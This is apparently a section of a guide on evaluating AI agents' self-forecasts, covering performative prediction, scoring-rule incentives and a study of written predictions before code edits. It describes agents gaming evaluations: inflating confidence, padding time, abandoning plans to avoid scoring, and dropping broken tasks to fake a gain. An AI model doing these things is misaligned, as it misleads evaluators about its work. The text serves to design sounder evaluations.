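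Asking an agent to predict its own future decisions causes a similar problem. Pęski and Stewart describe an oncologist who chooses between a blood test and a biopsy, then decides on treatment. Any payment scheme that rewards her for predicting whether she will prescribe chemotherapy will sometimes change which test she chooses. The same applies to a coding agent rewarded for predicting whether it will change its plan.

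These results require that the reward never changes the best action, whatever the agent believes. A scheme that fails this strict standard may still do little harm. But agents' actions nearly always affect what they learn and whether they succeed, so it is safer to collect later estimates without rewarding the acting agent for them.

### When stating the estimate changes the outcome

An agent's estimate can affect a run even if the agent always does its best, because other people may act on the estimate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasters in this position in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They write f(p) for the true probability of an event after the forecaster has stated p. The forecast is honest if f(p) = p, which makes p a *fixed point* of f.

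For example, suppose a user gives an agent a larger budget when it sounds confident, so that its chance of success is

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

The only honest estimate is 0.6, because the chance of success is 0.6 when the agent states 0.6. Its expected Brier score is 0.24. If the agent states 1 instead, the user provides more help, which raises the chance of success to 0.8 and improves the expected score to 0.20. The estimate with the best expected score is therefore 20 percentage points too high.

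Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, whichever smooth proper scoring rule the evaluator uses. For yes-or-no events, special rules can make that forecast's error as small as desired if the forecast's influence is limited. These rules are impractical because they must weight accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and describes a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits.

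A better approach is to hold the chance of success fixed while choosing the estimate, so that the forecaster gets no credit for changing it. In the example, the evaluator could observe the 80% success rate that follows an estimate of 1 and train the forecaster to predict 80%. The success rate would then fall to 70% in the next round and 65% in the one after, and the estimates would settle at 60%, where they match the success rate they produce.

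*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition to remove forecasters' incentive to steer the user towards a predictable action. Forecasters predict what would happen under each possible action, and each one's reward depends on how much better it does than its rival. A predictable action improves both forecasters' scores, so steering the user towards one gives neither an advantage.

### Comparing the remedies

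For evaluations, the cleanest remedy is the separate forecaster described earlier, a copy of the agent that can't act. This works only if the acting agent can't see the copy's estimates or share in its reward.

Scoring an estimate on a separate run, as in AgentTime, is a fair test of estimates made at the start of a task, when every run has the same chance of success. To score an estimate made at step 20 this way, evaluators have to restart from the state saved at that step, which takes more resources. They also can't use this method to test whether an agent recognises a lucky or unlucky attempt.

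Sometimes the acting agent must forecast its own run, for instance because developers are training it to do so. They can then keep the forecast reward small beside the task reward. Suppose success earns 1 point and the evaluator deducts w times the Brier score. If trying costs nothing, an agent with chance p expects

p − w × p(1 − p)

from trying and 0 from giving up. Trying is always better if w is below 1. If the evaluator scores 50 estimates during the run, their combined weight has to stay below 1.

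A small forecast reward can still change close decisions when effort is costly. Suppose an attempt has a 60% chance of success and uses tokens worth 0.5 points, so the expected gain is 0.1. With w = 0.5, the expected forecast penalty is 0.12, so the agent gives up. With w = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.024, so the agent tries. But if the tokens are worth 0.58 points, the expected gain falls to 0.02 and the agent gives up even with w = 0.1. Pęski and Stewart's theory suggests asking for the expected payoff after costs instead, which is an aligned question if the evaluator knows the costs.

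An agent scored on its time forecasts also needs a penalty for the time it takes. Otherwise, an agent that forecast 15 minutes and finished in 6 could wait another 9 to make its forecast exact. It has no reason to wait if the penalty for each extra minute is larger than the resulting gain in its forecast score. Weitzman's scheme for discouraging padded targets also helps, because it gives a small reward for every unit saved below the forecast.

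A bonus for success addresses the wider problem of rewarding forecasters for causing harm. For example, a company's internal market on whether a product will ship can reward employees for sabotaging the product (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009). The same paper identifies all the proper scoring rules that never reward such harmful actions, and shows that removing this incentive can require what it calls "overpayment".

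### Estimates for a plan and estimates for a run

Agents often change the odds without manipulation by finding a better approach partway through, as the research agents described earlier did when they switched search paths. Success after a switch doesn't show that the earlier estimate was too low, because that estimate may have been right for the old plan.

Suppose a coding agent gives plan A, a small patch, a 30% chance of working. If the patch fails, the agent will try plan B, a rewrite, which would then have a 50% chance. The chance that the run succeeds is

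0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

When plan A fails and the agent switches to another plan, its estimate that its current plan will succeed rises from 0.30 to 0.50, while its estimate that the run will succeed falls from 0.65 to 0.50. Both revisions are correct. An evaluator who didn't know which of the two the agent was estimating could think the run's chances had improved when they had fallen.

Evaluators should therefore ask for both numbers and label them. The estimate for the run already includes the chance of switching plans, so they can score it in the usual way even after a switch. If an agent hadn't thought of plan B at the start, its estimate for the run was too low, and revising it upward later doesn't erase that error.

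Evaluators can score an agent's estimate for plan A only if the agent carries out plan A. If they drop the estimate whenever the agent switches plans, the agent can avoid being scored on a bad forecast by abandoning the plan. *Joint Scoring Rules* cites a 2011 result by Chen and colleagues that forecasts for each possible action can be scored honestly if the decision maker sometimes chooses at random, giving every action some chance of selection. Evaluators could therefore save the state at each switch, restart a random 10% of those runs with an instruction to continue the old plan, and use the results to score the abandoned estimates.

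If the agent recommends a plan and is then scored on its forecast for that plan, a Brier score alone would reward it for recommending whichever plan has the most predictable result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to pay an expert for both the best recommendation and an honest forecast. As with the success bonus, the payment has to reflect how good the outcome is for the person who follows the advice.

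### Writing the prediction before the change

A change of plan is easy to justify afterwards. Evaluators can grade one fairly if the agent writes down three things before making the change:

- the reason, with the evidence that prompted it
- the expected effect, as a number on a named measure
- the success criterion, which must be the same as before.

The record also needs the protections of a committed first estimate, including a timestamp and a ban on editing.

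*Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that uses similar records. A coding agent repeatedly edits the software around a fixed language model to help the model solve more tasks. Before each edit, the agent writes a prediction that names the belief behind the edit, the tasks it should help and the result that would prove it wrong. After the evaluation, the agent compares the prediction with the raw results and updates a document of beliefs, each with a confidence level and evidence for and against. It then adds an entry to a history that it is not allowed to rewrite, so failed ideas stay on record.

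In one entry, the score changed after an edit, but the logs contained no sign that the new code had run. The agent marked the experiment void and didn't count the score change as support for its belief. Someone who saw only the scores could have wrongly concluded that the edit caused the change.

The agent could break the ban on rewriting, because the document is in its workspace and it updates the file itself. Evaluators who want a guarantee that nothing was rewritten need to keep their own copy.

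Chen and colleagues compared the method with a control that had the same logs, scores and budget but no belief document or predictions. The table gives the success rates on tasks that the agent hadn't used to guide its edits.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Control | With written predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-s (memory) | 400 | 53.3% | 60.8% |
| LoCoMo (memory) | 1,449 | 37.5% | 45.3% |
| GAIA (research with tools) | 99 | 34.3% | 49.5% |
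| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 372 | 76.6% | 79.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 66 | 47.0% | 49.2% |

The method did better on all five benchmarks, though by only about one and a half tasks on Terminal-Bench. Each figure comes from a single sequence of edits, so luck could explain some of the differences. Chen and colleagues left out a sixth benchmark because its results were too noisy. The same unedited software scored between 46% and 58% on it in four repeats, and neither method was consistently ahead.

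It is also unclear whether writing predictions caused the gains. In a smaller test on LongMemEval-s, a third version of the agent could keep free-form notes but made no formal predictions. Over three sequences each, the control averaged 43.0%, the notes version 42.7% and the full method 46.7%. Results within each method varied by 7 to 13 points, more than the difference between the averages.

The agent's predictions didn't visibly improve. In the two sequences with detailed records, it predicted a net gain before each of the 60 edits. The share of its predicted improvements that came true fell from 46% in the first half to 24% in the second on LongMemEval-s, and from 27% to 13% on LoCoMo. Much of the decline occurred because improvements became rarer as the software got better. After subtracting the rate at which question types improved anyway, the agent's advantage went from 8 percentage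 points to −2 on LongMemEval-s and from 7 to 5 on LoCoMo.

The belief document did contain useful information. Chen and colleagues asked a model that hadn't worked on the edits to predict which question types each of 40 edits would help. Its hit rate was 54% with the document, 46% with a version whose findings they had changed to be false, and 44% with no document. They removed each edit's own result from the document but used its final version, which included lessons from later edits. The test therefore shows that the document helps explain how edits work, but not that the agent could have predicted their effects at the time.

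### A justified switch and a moved target

One pair of edits on GAIA illustrates a justified revision. The agent believed that long histories made useful evidence hard to find, so it added a step that answered each question from a short summary. It predicted that success on the affected tasks would rise by at least 10 points. The step fixed five tasks but broke four others by replacing correct answers.

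Before its next edit, the agent recorded that problem as the reason for the change, which would make the summary step run only when the original answer was empty or a placeholder. It again predicted a gain of at least 10 points on the affected tasks and the loss of at most one reliably solved task. The grader and the tasks stayed the same. Five more tasks passed and no previously passing task failed, which raised the success rate on all 40 training tasks from 45% to 57.5%.

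The revision deserves credit because the agent based it on visible evidence and its predicted effect might not have appeared. The failed first prediction still counts against the agent's record. The grading was also too loose. The agent graded itself, and it described the affected group as about 10 to 15 tasks in the prediction but about 15 to 20 in the grade. Listing the tasks by name in advance would have prevented that discrepancy.

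An agent can easily change its target when the group of tasks is loosely defined. Suppose another agent makes the same first edit and has a list of 20 tasks, 8 of which passed before. It predicts a gain of at least 10 points, or two tasks. The edit recovers five tasks and breaks four, so 9 now pass. The prediction has failed because the gain is only 5 points.

The agent then calls the four broken tasks "unstable" and removes them from the list. Of the remaining 16 tasks, 4 passed before the edit and 9 pass now, so the success rate appears to have risen 31 points, from 25% to 56%. The predicted gain of 10 points had not occurred on the full list.

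Excluding unstable tasks can be legitimate, and Chen and colleagues do it to reduce noise. But the evaluator has to identify those tasks from repeated runs of the unedited software, before seeing which ones the edit broke. If the criterion turns out to be faulty, or the user asks for something different, the agent should make a new estimate under the new criterion. The old estimate keeps its original score unless a rule written before the run voids it.
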